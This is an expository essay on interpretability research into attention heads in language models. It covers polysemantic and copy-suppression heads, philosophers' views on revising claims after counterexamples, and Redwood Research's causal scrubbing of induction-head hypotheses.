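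In his exchange with the Redwood researchers, Olah imagined someone calling a neuron a golden retriever detector, then learning that it responds to U-shaped floppy ears, which several breeds have. The person had misunderstood the neuron, but it still does only one thing. Photographs of golden retrievers can help test whether the neuron detects ears or separately detects retrievers and some other breeds. If it detects ears, it should stay inactive when a photograph cuts off the retriever's ears. If it detects the breeds separately, losing the ears should matter much less.

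A critic said that induction heads also do other things, and cited the causal scrubbing results as evidence. Olah replied that the results mostly refined the account of what the heads do, and that he had always expected some heads to match several preceding tokens instead of one. The critic later agreed that the results were about a different question.

One such refinement concerns the two induction heads in layer 5 of GPT-2 small. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) compares them on random repeated tokens. When only one preceding token matched, head 5.5 put about 0.7 of its attention on the token that induction predicts, while head 5.1 put less than 0.3 there. When two or more matched, 5.1's share rose above 0.7. In ordinary text with longer matches, changing one token so that only one still matched reduced 5.1's average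 from 0.55 to 0.05, while 5.5 still averaged 0.43. So "induction head" is too broad a label for 5.1, because a single matching token is usually not enough to trigger it. The results don't suggest that 5.1 has a second function.

### Heads with several behaviours

Head 1.4 of a four-layer model without MLPs is harder to describe as doing one thing. In 2023, researchers noticed that it acted as a previous-token head in one part of a prompt about Python code and as an induction head in another. They ran the model on 5,000 prompts from its training data, producing about 5 million rows of attention weights, one for each position. They assigned a row to a behaviour if that behaviour accounted for at least 95 percent of the pattern. The most common behaviour was attention to the last few tokens, followed by attention to the markers at the start and end of the text.

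Many rows fitted none of the researchers' categories. At two kinds of indented line break, about 87 percent of rows did not fit. The researchers believed that much of this was attention to an earlier line break with deeper indentation. They then wrote prompts to bring out this behaviour and two others, and ablated the head by moving all its attention to the start marker.

| Behaviour | Prompts | Correct top prediction, before and after ablation | Probability of the correct token, before and after |
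|---|---|---|---|
| Induction | 120 | 93% → 25% | 0.28 → 0.09 |
| Attending to a deeper indentation | 50 | 100% → 4% | 0.55 → 0.11 |
| Attending to the last few tokens | 50 | 100% → 80% | 0.87 → 0.40 |

The head often attends to the start marker anyway, so this ablation probably didn't put the model in an abnormal state. The researchers also ablated the head at each of the other positions in the prompts, and this made little difference. The head was therefore doing something useful at the positions they had chosen.

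These results contradict the claim that head 1.4 does only induction. They are weaker evidence that its behaviours are unrelated, because the researchers could not work out how the head produces them. The prompts for induction and for deeper indentation both tested the head at an indented line break, so one mechanism might conceivably produce both behaviours.

Luger and colleagues had better evidence for the line-width head in Haiku 3.5, which attends between line breaks, between the two parts of a year and between the parts of a long word. They recorded the head's query, key and output for the pairs of tokens that produced its largest outputs. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to reduce these vectors to the few dimensions along which they varied most. The three behaviours formed separate clusters in the queries, the keys and the outputs. When the researchers browsed more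 text, they found few examples outside these three behaviours.

The separate clusters are evidence that the head doesn't just join the pieces of split words, even though in both "1776" and "interpretability" it attends from a later piece to an earlier one. A limit on the years is further evidence. The tokenizer splits every year from 1000 to 1999 into "1" and a three-digit number. Luger and colleagues broke down the attention score in individual examples and found one feature for the "1" interacting with another for the three digits, which suggested that the head would treat all these years alike. But when they tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986. A head that joined the pieces of any split word should treat 1990 like 1980. Luger and colleagues don't explain the cutoff.

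The cutoff also means that "attends from the last three digits of a year to the 1" is too broad a description. Luger and colleagues showed that the behaviour existed before they knew which inputs produced it. A head can be clearly polysemantic even if nobody can state any of its functions exactly.

Unrelated functions are also more likely to coexist in a head than in Olah's neuron, because a neuron can write in only one direction in the running state. If the neuron responded to both retrievers and train tickets, later layers would need the output of other neurons to determine which was present. A head can write line widths in one direction and years in another, so later components can read each from that head alone.

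Ablating a head removes all of its functions at once, so, as Kadem and Zheng point out, it can show that the head is important without showing which function makes it important. The experiment on head 1.4 reduced this problem by ablating the head at one position at a time, on prompts written for one behaviour.

### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 in GPT-2 small had two labels that looked specific to different tasks. On IOI sentences, it acts as a negative name mover, lowering the score of the correct name. On repeated random tokens, it attends to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence and makes that token less likely, so it looks like the opposite of an induction head.

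McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, explain both with one rule:

1. Earlier layers predict a token that has already appeared in the text.
2. Head 10.7 attends back to that token.
3. It lowers the token's score.

For example, after "All's fair in love and", earlier layers predict "love" again. The head attends to "love" and suppresses it, which leaves more probability for "war". On IOI sentences, the name movers have predicted "Mary" by the time the head runs, so it suppresses "Mary", though not enough to change the answer. On repeated random tokens, induction heads have predicted the next token in the sequence, so the head suppresses that token. The rule involves neither names nor repeated sequences, and the earlier labels describe what the head does in two situations where other heads happen to copy the right answer.

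The head's weights support the rule. McDougall and colleagues calculated what the head would write if it attended entirely to a given token. For 84.7 percent of the vocabulary, the token's own score was among the ten that fell most. They also calculated which token the head would attend to if the model were predicting a given one. For 95.7 percent of the vocabulary, the head would attend to the predicted token itself. On real web text, in 78 percent of the cases where the head attended strongly to a token, that token was among the ten it suppressed most.

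To see how much of the head's behaviour the rule covers, they removed everything else. From what the head writes about each earlier token, they kept only the part that lowers that token's own score. They kept even this only for the 5 percent of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly at that point, and replaced the rest with averages. They compared the resulting predictions with the intact model's using KL divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. The share of the head's effect that the rule explains is

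$$1 - \frac{\overline{D}_{\text{rule}}}{\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}},$$

where $\overline{D}_{\text{rule}}$ is the average divergence when only copy suppression remains and $\overline{D}_{\text{mean}}$ is the average divergence when the head's entire direct effect is replaced by its average. If these were 0.023 and 0.100, the rule would explain 77 percent. The actual figure was 76.9 percent on web text like that used to train GPT-2. On the one percent of cases where removing the head changed the predictions most, it was 88.1 percent.

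This is unusually high coverage for a claim about ordinary text, but it doesn't show that the head does only copy suppression. McDougall and colleagues also applied the two restrictions separately. Keeping only the most strongly predicted tokens preserved 95.2 percent of the effect, while keeping only the suppression of the attended token preserved 81.1 percent. So most of what the rule misses is something the head writes other than suppression of the attended token. This might be a second function or a side effect of suppression, such as lowering the scores of closely related words.

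What triggers the head is less well understood than what it does. If the head attended to a token only because the model was predicting it, the part of the query that represents predictions should be enough to reproduce the head's attention. When McDougall and colleagues kept only that part, they recovered less of the head's behaviour, so other information in the running state must also affect where it attends. They say they can't explain exactly when the head suppresses a token, or how strongly. The 76.9 percent doesn't reflect this gap, because that test used the head's actual attention weights.

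The rule should also make the two behaviours occur together in other models. McDougall and colleagues scored heads in several model families on both behaviours and found a strong correlation among heads with positive scores on both. This evidence is weaker than it sounds because it leaves out the other heads. The peer-reviewed version, *Copy Suppression* (2024), compares reverse-induction scores with copy suppression on web text and reports that some heads do only one. So the evidence that one function explains both labels is good for head 10.7, but a researcher who finds a similar head in another model would have to test whether the same is true there.

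### Broad functions that resist precise description

Induction may be a special case of a broader function. Luger and colleagues found a head in Haiku 3.5 that does ordinary induction, but in one poem it attended from "gleam" to the line break after "dream". "Gleam" had not appeared before, so no token was repeated. The largest contribution to the attention score came from one feature for an "ea" sound at the end of a line and another for a line break after an "ee" sound. The head then copied the line break, as an ordinary induction head would.

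This differs from ordinary induction only in how the head matches tokens. The researchers also found heads that match opposites, family terms such as "aunt" and "uncle", or the first items of two lists. Strictly speaking, the poem contradicts the claim that this head does only literal induction. But it is easy to state a wider function that covers both cases: the head finds an earlier token that resembles the current one in some respect and copies what came next. To test this, a researcher would have to specify in advance which resemblances count for which head.

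The answer-selection head is a less clear case. It picks out the correct option in multiple-choice questions but is most active on other text. PCA showed one continuous cloud instead of clusters, so Luger and colleagues looked at which features interact in the head. They studied a multiple-choice question, a sentiment classification task and a dialogue between two speakers. In each, the head copied something that the model had marked as relevant, attending to it from a position where the model was about to produce matching content.

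The features involved in these examples were entirely different, so the head might have many functions that merely look alike. To check, the researchers took the feature for "correct answer" and looked for other features that produce nearly the same key when they pass through the head's weights. The features they found mark content as relevant in other contexts. These features are almost perpendicular to one another in the running state, but the head's weights map them close together. The researchers got the same result for queries. When they ran the same check on the line-width head, starting with a feature about years, they found only other features about years.

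Their "best guess" is that the answer-selection head is monosemantic. If so, "answer selection" is too narrow a description, and the head has a more general role in repeating earlier content. They aren't fully convinced, partly because they looked at only a handful of examples. They also don't have a description precise enough to check for exceptions across a whole dataset, so they can say only that everything so far has fitted a loose template.

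### What counts as evidence for one function

Separate clusters, as in the line-width head, are a useful first sign that a head has several functions. Luger and colleagues treat them as a source of hypotheses, not a test. PCA shows the dimensions with the most variation, but these may not affect the attention score. Two behaviours can therefore look separate even though the difference between them doesn't affect the score, or look the same because they differ only in a dimension that PCA left out.

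Checking which features the head's weights map together avoids some of this, because it is based on what the head can distinguish. If two features produce the same key, the head can't treat them differently when computing attention scores. But the result depends on the features a separate network has learned to extract. That network might have split one concept into many features, and it would then be unsurprising for the head to treat them alike.

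Another approach is to ablate a head and count what changes. For image-generating models, *What Drives Compositional Generalization in Visual Generative Models?* (2025) calls a head polysemantic if ablating it affects the model's handling of several properties, such as colour and shape, by more than a set threshold. The result depends on the threshold and the list of properties. A head that only found the outlines of objects might affect both shape and size, and would then count as polysemantic despite having a single function.

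Finding one rule that predicts both behaviours is better evidence that the head has one function. In the case of copy suppression, the two old labels gave no reason to expect the head to suppress "love" in a proverb, but the common rule predicted this and thousands of similar cases on ordinary text. Failing to find such a rule is weak evidence for several functions, since the right rule may not have occurred to anyone yet.

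Luger and colleagues suggest a more direct test, which they haven't yet run. For the line-width head, a researcher would look for three new heads, each with only one of the three behaviours, that together reproduce the original head's output. Each new head would also need a single recognisable function on ordinary text, because one can divide any head into parts that add up to it, for example by splitting its output matrix.

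He, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to do this automatically for whole layers. In *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, they replaced the 12 heads in each layer of Pythia-160M with about 6,000 smaller ones, with only 64 active at each token. Many had recognisable but very narrow functions. One did induction only when the next word was "you", another only for last names and another only in Italian. By this count, an ordinary induction head might have hundreds of functions.

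That count is misleading, because each small head can write in only one direction. As Luger and colleagues note, this forces the method to split any function that copies many different things, even if it would be better described as one. In *Progress on Attention*, Jermyn, Lindsey and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that there may be no natural place to stop splitting. When they grouped learned features that share an attention pattern, the groups ranged smoothly from small to large. They had thought they might instead find many small groups for narrow associations and a few large ones for copying. If this smooth range reflects how attention works, the number of functions a head has may depend partly on how finely a researcher divides them.

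A head may also contain only part of a function. He and colleagues found that about a quarter of their small heads corresponded to several of the original heads, and the one for "you" was split almost equally between two. Jermyn and colleagues found that features restricted to a single original head were harder to interpret and usually needed two to four times as many active features to reach the same accuracy. Luger and colleagues, more cautiously, suspect that such shared functions exist but know of no confirmed example in a real language model of a behaviour that makes sense only when several heads are studied together. Until someone finds one, an odd attention pattern in one head could be a second function, part of a wider one or a fragment of something that other heads complete.

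### Descriptions that are too vague

A vague enough description can nearly always cover two different behaviours. "Attends to relevant earlier information" covers every head in this section, including all three behaviours of the line-width head. That description would have fitted whatever the researchers found, so it gives no reason to call any of these heads monosemantic. Such vagueness also protects a description from refutation.

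Successor heads, which turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "1" into "2", show how easily one can regroup behaviours. "Successor Heads: Recurring, Interpretable Attention Heads In The Wild" calls them polysemantic because they also complete acronyms, copy tokens and favour larger numbers. But counting up and favouring larger numbers both depend on order, and completing an acronym is a kind of copying, so someone could reduce the list to two functions without running an experiment. To show that counting up and favouring larger numbers are one function, they would need to find that the head does both with the same weights, or that changing its representation of order affects both.

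A broad description should rule something out. Copy suppression would be the wrong description of head 10.7 if the head regularly lowered the scores of tokens that the model wasn't predicting. McDougall and colleagues found that removing the head's direct effect changed GPT-2 small from overconfident overall to underconfident, so one could describe it even more broadly as a calibration head. That description may be true, but we couldn't tell from it which tokens the head attends to or which scores it lowers. McDougall and colleagues also allow that the change in confidence may be a by-product of suppressing copied tokens.

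A broad description of a head also implies that some changes to the input shouldn't matter, which experimenters can test. *Start Making Sense(s)* did this with heads that seemed to work out the meaning of ambiguous words. If a head disambiguates words in general, the position and part of speech of the word that gives the clue shouldn't matter much. The broad label fitted the original sentences equally well in two Pythia models, but the heads' behaviour was fairly robust to such changes in the model with 410 million parameters and much less so in the one with 14 million. The paper suggests that the smaller model's heads may have simpler functions that contribute to disambiguation.

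The answer-selection head needs a test like this. Calling content "relevant" would explain nothing if the only sign of relevance were that the head attended to it. The features give some independent evidence, since a researcher can see, without looking at this head, that the model has marked an answer as correct. But the description doesn't yet specify which kinds of relevance the head responds to, so it is unclear what would count as an exception.

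*Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) found that altering certain heads could improve a model's translations in several unrelated ways, across different languages and grammatical problems. It calls these heads "general-purpose" and suggests that their outputs share some component. If so, each head would have one broad function, but until someone identifies the shared component, each could equally have several functions.

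### How common polysemantic heads are

In 2024, Kissane and colleagues tried to count the polysemantic heads in GPT-2 small. They trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer and, for each of the model's 144 heads, judged whether the ten features to which it contributed most were related. All ten were related in 14 heads, so they estimated that about 90 percent of heads have at least two functions. In the abstract, they put this slightly more strongly, as "at least 90%".

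They checked one of these heads without the autoencoder. Head 10.2 seemed both to copy digits, as in "Image 2/8 … Image 5/8", and to complete web addresses. On artificial prompts for each task, ablating it raised the loss more than ablating any other head in its layer. This is good evidence that 10.2 contributes to both tasks, but it covers only one head out of 130.

The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Ten features are few, so some of the 14 heads may have other functions that didn't make the list. The researchers may also have counted one broad function as several. In an earlier write-up, they classed head 5.10 as polysemantic because its features tracked unrelated topics, but added that one could see it as a single general "context" head. They classed head 8.1 as plausibly monosemantic because all its features involved copying prepositions, although the prepositions differed.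 Eight heads had only one or two features unrelated to the rest. If these had counted as monosemantic, the estimate would have been 85 percent.

He et al. misread that write-up when they cite it as reporting failed attempts to interpret more than 90 percent of GPT-2's heads. The write-up offers descriptions of all the heads and concludes that most of them need more than one.

No newer estimate of this kind seems to exist for a larger model, and researchers disagree about the effect of size. Kadem and Zheng write that each head appears to have more functions in larger models. Elhelo and Geva (2024), in *Inferring Functionality of Attention Heads from their Parameters*, tested six models for 20 relations, such as country to capital or verb to past tense. They used a head's weights to calculate which tokens it would promote after attending to a given one, and counted the head as implementing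 a relation if the right token was near the top for at least 15 percent of the pairs. By this measure, a single head implemented more relations in smaller models than in larger ones.

The two claims may be about different things. Testing heads against a list of 20 relations can't reveal functions outside the list, and larger models may have more of those. Some of the relations also overlap, such as copying and copying names, so a head that copied everything would count as having at least two functions. Elhelo and Geva also used GPT-4o to describe what heads in GPT-2 XL and Pythia 6.9B do, and got descriptions for 62 percent of them. That shows how many heads have a recognisable pattern in their weights, but such a head can still have several functions.

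Olah thinks most induction heads mainly do induction, based on an informal look at many random examples. He considers previous-token heads even clearer cases of a single function, although the results for head 2.6 in Pythia-160M don't fit this view well. He also thinks it is hard to tell a monosemantic head from one with a strong main function and some weak extra ones, and that induction heads may well be the second kind.

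A head with one dominant function is good enough for many purposes, because its other functions will interfere only slightly when a researcher studies a circuit. A count of polysemantic heads doesn't distinguish such a head from one with three equally important functions. Head 10.7 could count as polysemantic or not, depending on what makes up the 23 percent of its effect that copy suppression doesn't explain.

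## When a revised claim is an improvement

When a head does something that its label doesn't cover, researchers usually revise the label instead of dropping it. They may have learned something about the head, or they may only have reworded the claim so that the evidence no longer counts against it. Both kinds of revision fit everything observed so far, so the test is whether researchers can use the new label to predict what the head will do on new text. They can with "an induction head that needs two matching tokens", but not with "an induction head that acts when the context calls for it".

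### Popper's rule for added hypotheses

Karl Popper, the philosopher who argued that a scientific theory must be open to refutation, wrote in 1934 that scientists may rescue a theory by adding a hypothesis only if the addition makes the theory more testable.

Suppose researchers claim that H does induction at every repeated token, then find that it does nothing at most repeated full stops. They could revise the claim to say that H acts only where induction is appropriate. But if the only sign that induction is appropriate is that H acts, no observation can contradict the revised claim. They could instead say that H ignores tokens whose earlier uses are a poor guide to what follows them, such as full stops, which almost anything can follow. This revision makes new predictions that could turn out to be false. If the researchers ranked all tokens by how well their earlier uses predict the next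 token, without looking at H, then H should respond less to tokens lower in the ranking. For example, it should mostly ignore "the" and respond to rare surnames.

The rule is easy to misapply, because a revision that looks like an excuse may have testable consequences that nobody has worked out yet. Popper's own example of a bad addition was the hypothesis that moving objects shrink in their direction of motion. Physicists had introduced it after they failed to detect the Earth's motion through the ether, the substance light was thought to travel through. Popper thought the hypothesis had no testable consequences of its own. The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum pointed out that it did, and that physicists had tested them in 1932. Popper largely accepted the correction.

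### Lakatos on counterexamples

The philosopher Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians react to counterexamples. His main case was Euler's formula, the claim that for any solid with flat faces, the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces is 2. For a cube, 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. But a cube with a smaller cube hollowed out of its middle has twice as many of each, so the result is 16 − 24 + 12 = 4.

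Head 5.1 in GPT-2 small is a similar problem for the claim that an induction head acts whenever the current token has occurred before. Kissane and colleagues found that one matching token is usually not enough to make this head act.

Lakatos used the term "monster-barring" for redefining a term to exclude a counterexample. For example, a mathematician can reply that a hollow cube was never a real polyhedron. An interpretability researcher can similarly reply that a single matching token was never a real repetition. If the only reason for the new definition is to exclude the awkward case, it teaches us nothing about polyhedra or attention heads.

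It is more honest to list the exception, saying that the formula holds for all solids except hollow ones, or to restrict the formula to a class that seems safe, such as solids without dents or holes. The equivalents for head 5.1 are "does induction except at single matches" and "does induction on repeated random tokens". Both may well be true, but listing exceptions doesn't show whether there are more, and restricting the claim may exclude cases where the original was right.

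Lakatos preferred to find the step in the proof that fails for the counterexample and make that step a condition of the theorem. One proof of Euler's formula begins by removing a face and stretching the remaining surface flat. This is impossible for the hollow cube, because its inner surface is a separate piece. The revised theorem covers solids whose surface can be stretched flat once a face is removed. This condition comes from the reason the formula works, so we can also use it to decide cases that nobody had considered.

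Claims about heads have no proofs, but a proposed mechanism can play the same part. Suppose each matching token adds 3 to the attention score of an earlier position, the first token in the text has a constant score of 4, and all other scores are negligible. With one match, the head puts

$$\frac{e^3}{e^3 + e^4} \approx 0.27$$

of its attention on the token that induction predicts, and with two matches it puts $e^6/(e^6 + e^4) \approx 0.88$ there. These scores are invented, but they fit the measurements of head 5.1. The exception for single matches now follows from the mechanism, because one match can't outweigh the resting position. The mechanism also implies something new. If an experimenter prevents the head from attending to the first token, a single match should be enough.

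Lakatos later applied similar ideas to whole series of scientific theories, which he called research programmes. A programme is progressive if each new version predicts something the previous one didn't, and some of these predictions turn out to be true. It is degenerating if its revisions only account for facts already known. The revised claim about head 5.1 was progressive because Kissane and colleagues formed it using random tokens, and it then held up in ordinary text. A claim that gains an exception for full stops, then one for line breaks, then one for the word "to" is degenerating, even if each exception is accurate.

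Lakatos set no deadline by which a degenerating programme must recover. In 1815, William Prout suggested that the weight of every atom is a whole multiple of hydrogen's. Chlorine's measured weight of about 35.5 conflicted with this for a century, until researchers found that ordinary chlorine is a mixture of atoms with weights close to 35 and 37. A researcher who keeps working on a troubled claim about a head may therefore be vindicated, but in the meantime other people have little reason to rely on the claim.

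### How causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (December 2022) contains the best-documented series of revisions to a claim about attention heads. Causal scrubbing turns a hypothesis about a model into a set of activation replacements that should not worsen the model's performance if the hypothesis is right.

Consider a small model that receives three numbers and has to output whether either of the first two is greater than 3. Under the hypothesis, component A checks the first number, component B checks the second, and component D combines the results. The third number and component C are irrelevant. On the input (5, 6, 7), the hypothesis allows two kinds of replacement:

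1. An experimenter may give C the value it has on any other input, because C is supposed to be irrelevant.
2. An experimenter may give A the value it has on (8, 0, 4), because 8 is also greater than 3 and A is supposed to register nothing else.

The method makes as many of these replacements as the hypothesis allows in a single run, then measures the model's performance. Redwood Research preferred this resampling to substituting zeros or averages because the usual claim is that a component's output carries no relevant information about the current input, not that the model could do without the component.

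The researchers applied the method to the two-layer model from the Dursley example, which has eight heads in each layer. Heads 1.5 and 1.6 looked like induction heads, and 0.0 looked like a previous-token head. The simple hypothesis, based on the two-head mechanism, specifies where each of the induction heads' inputs comes from:

- The query depends only on the current token.
- The key depends only on what head 0.0 reads at the previous position.
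- The value depends only on the token at the position it comes from.

For each text, the researchers drew one other text at random and used it to replace everything else that enters these heads.

They tested the hypothesis on web text, but only at certain tokens. For each token, they compared two ways of predicting what comes next. The first used only what usually follows that token, and the second also gave weight to what had followed it earlier in the same text. They kept the tokens for which the second way was better on average. They didn't check whether induction would give the right answer in each case, because they also wanted to explain how the model decides when to use it. Their hypotheses explained less when tested on all tokens.

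### What "35 percent" means

Ablating the induction heads raises the loss from 0.160 to 0.213, and the researchers scored each hypothesis by how much of this increase it avoided:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}} = \frac{0.213 - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{0.053}.$$

A hypothesis scores 100 percent if scrubbing leaves the loss at 0.160, and 0 percent if scrubbing raises the loss as much as replacing the heads' output altogether. The simple hypothesis scored 35 percent, which corresponds to a loss of about 0.194.

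The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes the score as an arithmetic aid for comparing losses and notes that it can exceed 100 percent or be negative, so it isn't a fraction, although it looks like one. A scrubbed loss of 0.150 would score 119 percent, which could happen if scrubbing removed something that had been hurting the model. A scrubbed loss of 0.220 would score −13 percent.

The score also depends on the baseline. In the appendix, the baseline is the loss after shuffling the correct answers so that they no longer match the model's outputs, whereas the induction study used the loss after ablating only the induction heads. If shuffling raised the loss to 5, the simple hypothesis would score 99 percent with the same scrubbed loss of 0.194.

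The method's other main test, on a small model that judges whether brackets are balanced, shows how misleading a high score can be. The full hypothesis about that model recovered 72 percent against the shuffled baseline, but the scrubbed model's loss was 1.22, which is worse than a constant guess. A model that always gave a 26 percent chance of balance, the true frequency, would have had a loss of 0.573. The hypothesis may still have been partly right, because the original model was extremely confident and scrubbing turned some of its confident answers into mistakes that raised the loss sharply.

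When the researchers scrubbed one input at a time, they recovered 51 percent for the query, 79 percent for the key and 90 percent for the value. Multiplying these gives 36 percent, close to the combined score of 35 percent, and the same calculation comes within two points for every later version of the hypothesis. We would expect this if the induction heads need a good query, key and value together, so that modest errors in each combine into a large one. The 35 percent score therefore doesn't mean that the heads do something else the other 65 percent of the time.

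### The revisions

The researchers then changed the hypothesis to let more information through, guided by attention patterns and by the scrubbing results themselves.

| Version | Main change | Query | Key | Value | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple hypothesis | | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Revision 1 | All first-layer heads contribute, with typical attention weights | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
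| Revision 2 | Queries and keys can use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Revision 3 | Four first-layer heads run normally for queries and keys | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| Revision 4 | As revision 2, with three of those heads treated as attending to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

Revision 1 expanded the claim to include a side effect of the first layer. Many first-layer heads put some attention on the current token, which adds a transformed copy of that token to the running state. The induction heads could learn to rely on this copy. The researchers let the copy reach the induction heads but took the first-layer attention weights from the other text, so the induction heads could use only what is typical of those weights.

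Revision 2 allowed longer matches. In "Mrs. Durs", both " D" and "urs" match the earlier "Dursley", and a match on both is better evidence that "ley" comes next than a match on only one. The researchers tried several sets of positions and found that the last three tokens were the smallest set that captured nearly all of the benefit.

The next problem was a group of first-layer heads that attend to copies of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one passage, head 0.2 attended to every "Democratic" so far. Head 0.5 behaves similarly, and 0.1 does to some extent. Earlier copies are in different places in each text, so using attention weights from another text makes these heads attend to the wrong positions. Revision 3 avoided this by letting these three heads and the previous-token head run normally.

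Revision 4 replaced this permission with an explanation. A first-layer head reads only the tokens, and in this model the values contain no information about position, so a head reads the same thing from an earlier "Democratic" as from the current one. If it attends only to copies of the current token, its output should be the same as if it attended only to its own position. The researchers calculated that output and took the difference between it and the head's real output from the other text. The query score fell only from 98 to 97 percent, so the explanation was almost exactly right for queries.

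The researchers also tried a fifth version, which recovered 89 percent. The previous-token head sometimes attends to a token other than the previous one. In "I've", for example, it attends from "ve" to "I" and skips the apostrophe. The researchers called a position atypical if the previous token was "a", "an" or part of certain quotation marks, or if the current token was a full stop or "to". They took the head's attention weights from another text at a position of the same type. This raised the key score from 91 to 94 percent. They acknowledged that the rule was somewhat wrong, since the head doesn't deviate in the same way at all atypical positions.

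In Lakatos's terms, revision 4 builds in a condition derived from the mechanism, and the fifth version lists exceptions. The listed exceptions may be accurate, but the list doesn't explain why "a" is one of them. A rule that the previous-token head skips words that carry little information would give the researchers something new to check, because the head should then often skip "the" as well, which isn't on the list.

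### Coverage and specificity

Revision 3 scores highest, but the researchers were dissatisfied with it because it makes few claims about the four heads it lets run normally. Those heads could attend anywhere and write anything, and the hypothesis would still hold. Revision 4 scores lower but rules out more, because it implies that the exact positions the three copy-matching heads attend to don't matter, and that the previous-token head needs only its typical attention weights.

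Coverage is the share of a head's behaviour or effect that a claim accounts for, and specificity is how much the claim rules out. Specificity has a fairly clear meaning in causal scrubbing, where one hypothesis is more specific than another if it allows all the same replacements and some further ones. The hypothesis that everything in the model matters allows no replacements, so it always scores 100 percent and explains nothing. Allowing more replacements usually lowers the score. In the bracket model, Redwood Research had one claim about which three heads matter and two more about how those heads get their information. The first claim scored 88 percent when combined with one of the further claims, 84 percent with the other, and 72 percent with both.

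Most of the five-point difference between revisions 3 and 4 comes from the keys, whose score fell from 97 to 91 percent because revision 4 again restricted the previous-token head to typical weights. Someone who wants to know how induction heads form their queries should prefer revision 4, which scores one point lower on the queries but explains what three more heads contribute. Revision 3 might reasonably be preferred by someone who only wants to know which heads are involved.

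For the same reason, the rise from 35 to 91 percent is weaker evidence of progress than it looks. Each of the first three revisions gave the induction heads back some information that the previous version had replaced, which would usually raise the score even if the reasoning behind the revision were poor. Revision 2's comparison of different sets of positions is better evidence because it shows that the last three tokens were especially useful. The researchers also used scrubbing both to find and to score their revisions, and they worked with a single model. Testing another model would have been a better check on whether they had fitted the hypothesis to the details of this one.

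One hypothesis isn't always clearly more specific than another. For example, it might describe the queries in more detail and the keys in less. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* favors specific explanations, other things being equal, but leaves the definition of specificity open. A researcher comparing two such claims has to say which kind of information matters more for their purpose.

A specific hypothesis can also score well while being false. The appendix gives the example of a model asked for one bit of a scrambled number, when it can't work out the bit. In easy rounds it gains 2 points for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, so it guesses. In hard rounds it would gain 10 for a right answer and lose 20 for a wrong one, so it answers "I don't know" and scores 0. With equal numbers of easy and hard rounds, it averages 0.25 points per round.

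Scrubbing can also be applied to the false hypothesis that the model guesses in easy rounds and answers correctly in hard ones. For each hard round, it substitutes the model's output from another round in which, under the hypothesis, the model would give the same answer. Half of these outputs come from easy rounds in which the model happened to guess that answer. The scrubbed model therefore gains 10 points in half of the hard rounds and loses nothing in the others. Its average over all rounds is about 2.6 points, ten times the real model's, because the correct answers came from the hypothesis itself.

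Redwood Research notes that a model may have some attention heads that apply a rule of thumb and others, like the negative name movers in the IOI circuit, that suppress it where it doesn't apply. If a hypothesis leaves out the suppressing heads, the rule will seem to contribute more than it does, which can hide the fact that the hypothesis also omits a component that helps. Redwood suggests letting an opponent add detail to the hypothesis. If an added detail changes the score considerably, the original hypothesis left out something important.

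### Refuted or refined

The researchers concluded that the simple hypothesis was "quite incorrect" for these heads. Olah saw the result as a refinement, which was the point of his golden retriever example.

Olah could cite the 2021 paper, in which Elhage and colleagues wrote that some two-layer models develop a head that looks further back than the previous token, presumably to allow longer matches. This makes his statement that he had always expected such matches more credible than an unrecorded memory would be. But they wrote only that induction heads *can* be more complicated, which did not predict Redwood's result and would still have been true if the last three tokens had turned out not to matter in Redwood's model.

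Olsson and colleagues had published their larger study of induction heads nine months earlier. When the Redwood researchers described the experiment to some of that team and asked how much loss the simple hypothesis would recover, they guessed roughly right. It would therefore be unfair to say that the low score overturned what experts believed. But many readers had learned only the simple version, and the experts' guesses don't make that version more accurate.

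Olah did concede one error. The 2021 paper had concluded that the induction heads in its two-layer model relied on just one first-layer head. Its evidence was a diagram of how strongly each second-layer head reads what each first-layer head writes, which the team measured from the size of products of weight matrices. A bug in the team's software rearranged these products. The result was large when an induction head formed its query from the same directions that the previous-token head writes in, the connection the simple account predicts, but the calculation filtered out other kinds of connection. In the corrected diagram, two of the induction heads also rely on a head that attends to the last several tokens. The assumption that the software worked was one of Duhem's faulty auxiliary assumptions, but here the fault hid evidence against the claim instead of making the claim look false.

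The two sides also hadn't agreed on how to interpret 35 percent. Buck Shlegeris, one of the Redwood researchers, wrote in the comments on *Causal Scrubbing* a few months later that he had been wrong to think he knew what the numbers meant. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it had scored 95 percent, but given the lower scores, he couldn't tell whether the explanations were useful or so incomplete as to be worthless. He proposed judging an explanation by what people can do with it, such as constructing inputs that fool the model.

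In an even later review, he said the results had shown that induction heads were not the simple circuit many people claimed, and had led the group to abandon interpretability. Another commenter had used a similar test on a published explanation of how small models do modular arithmetic, and found that it held up quite well. Low scores are therefore not inevitable, at least for very small models.

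*Some common confusion about induction heads* leaves open whether the simple account is "mostly true but missing details" or "only a small part of what's going on". It also suggests that this account may be the best short description available, even if it leaves out a great deal. If a researcher could choose only one source each for the query, key and value, probably no other choice would recover more loss.

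The experiments refute the claim that the induction heads in Redwood's model use only the sources of information named in the simple hypothesis. The hypothesis was least accurate about queries and nearly right about values. The experiments also count against the claim that the two-head mechanism accounts for most of what these heads contribute, though "most" has no exact meaning when the score isn't a fraction.

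These experiments don't refute the claim that the heads do induction. In every version of the hypothesis, the heads match the current text to earlier text and copy what came next. The researchers thought the heads probably do other things too, but none of these experiments was designed to test that. The claim that a previous-token head and a second-layer head can together produce induction also stands. The 2021 paper used a different model, and the evidence against the simple account of that model comes from the corrected diagram, not the scrubbing scores.

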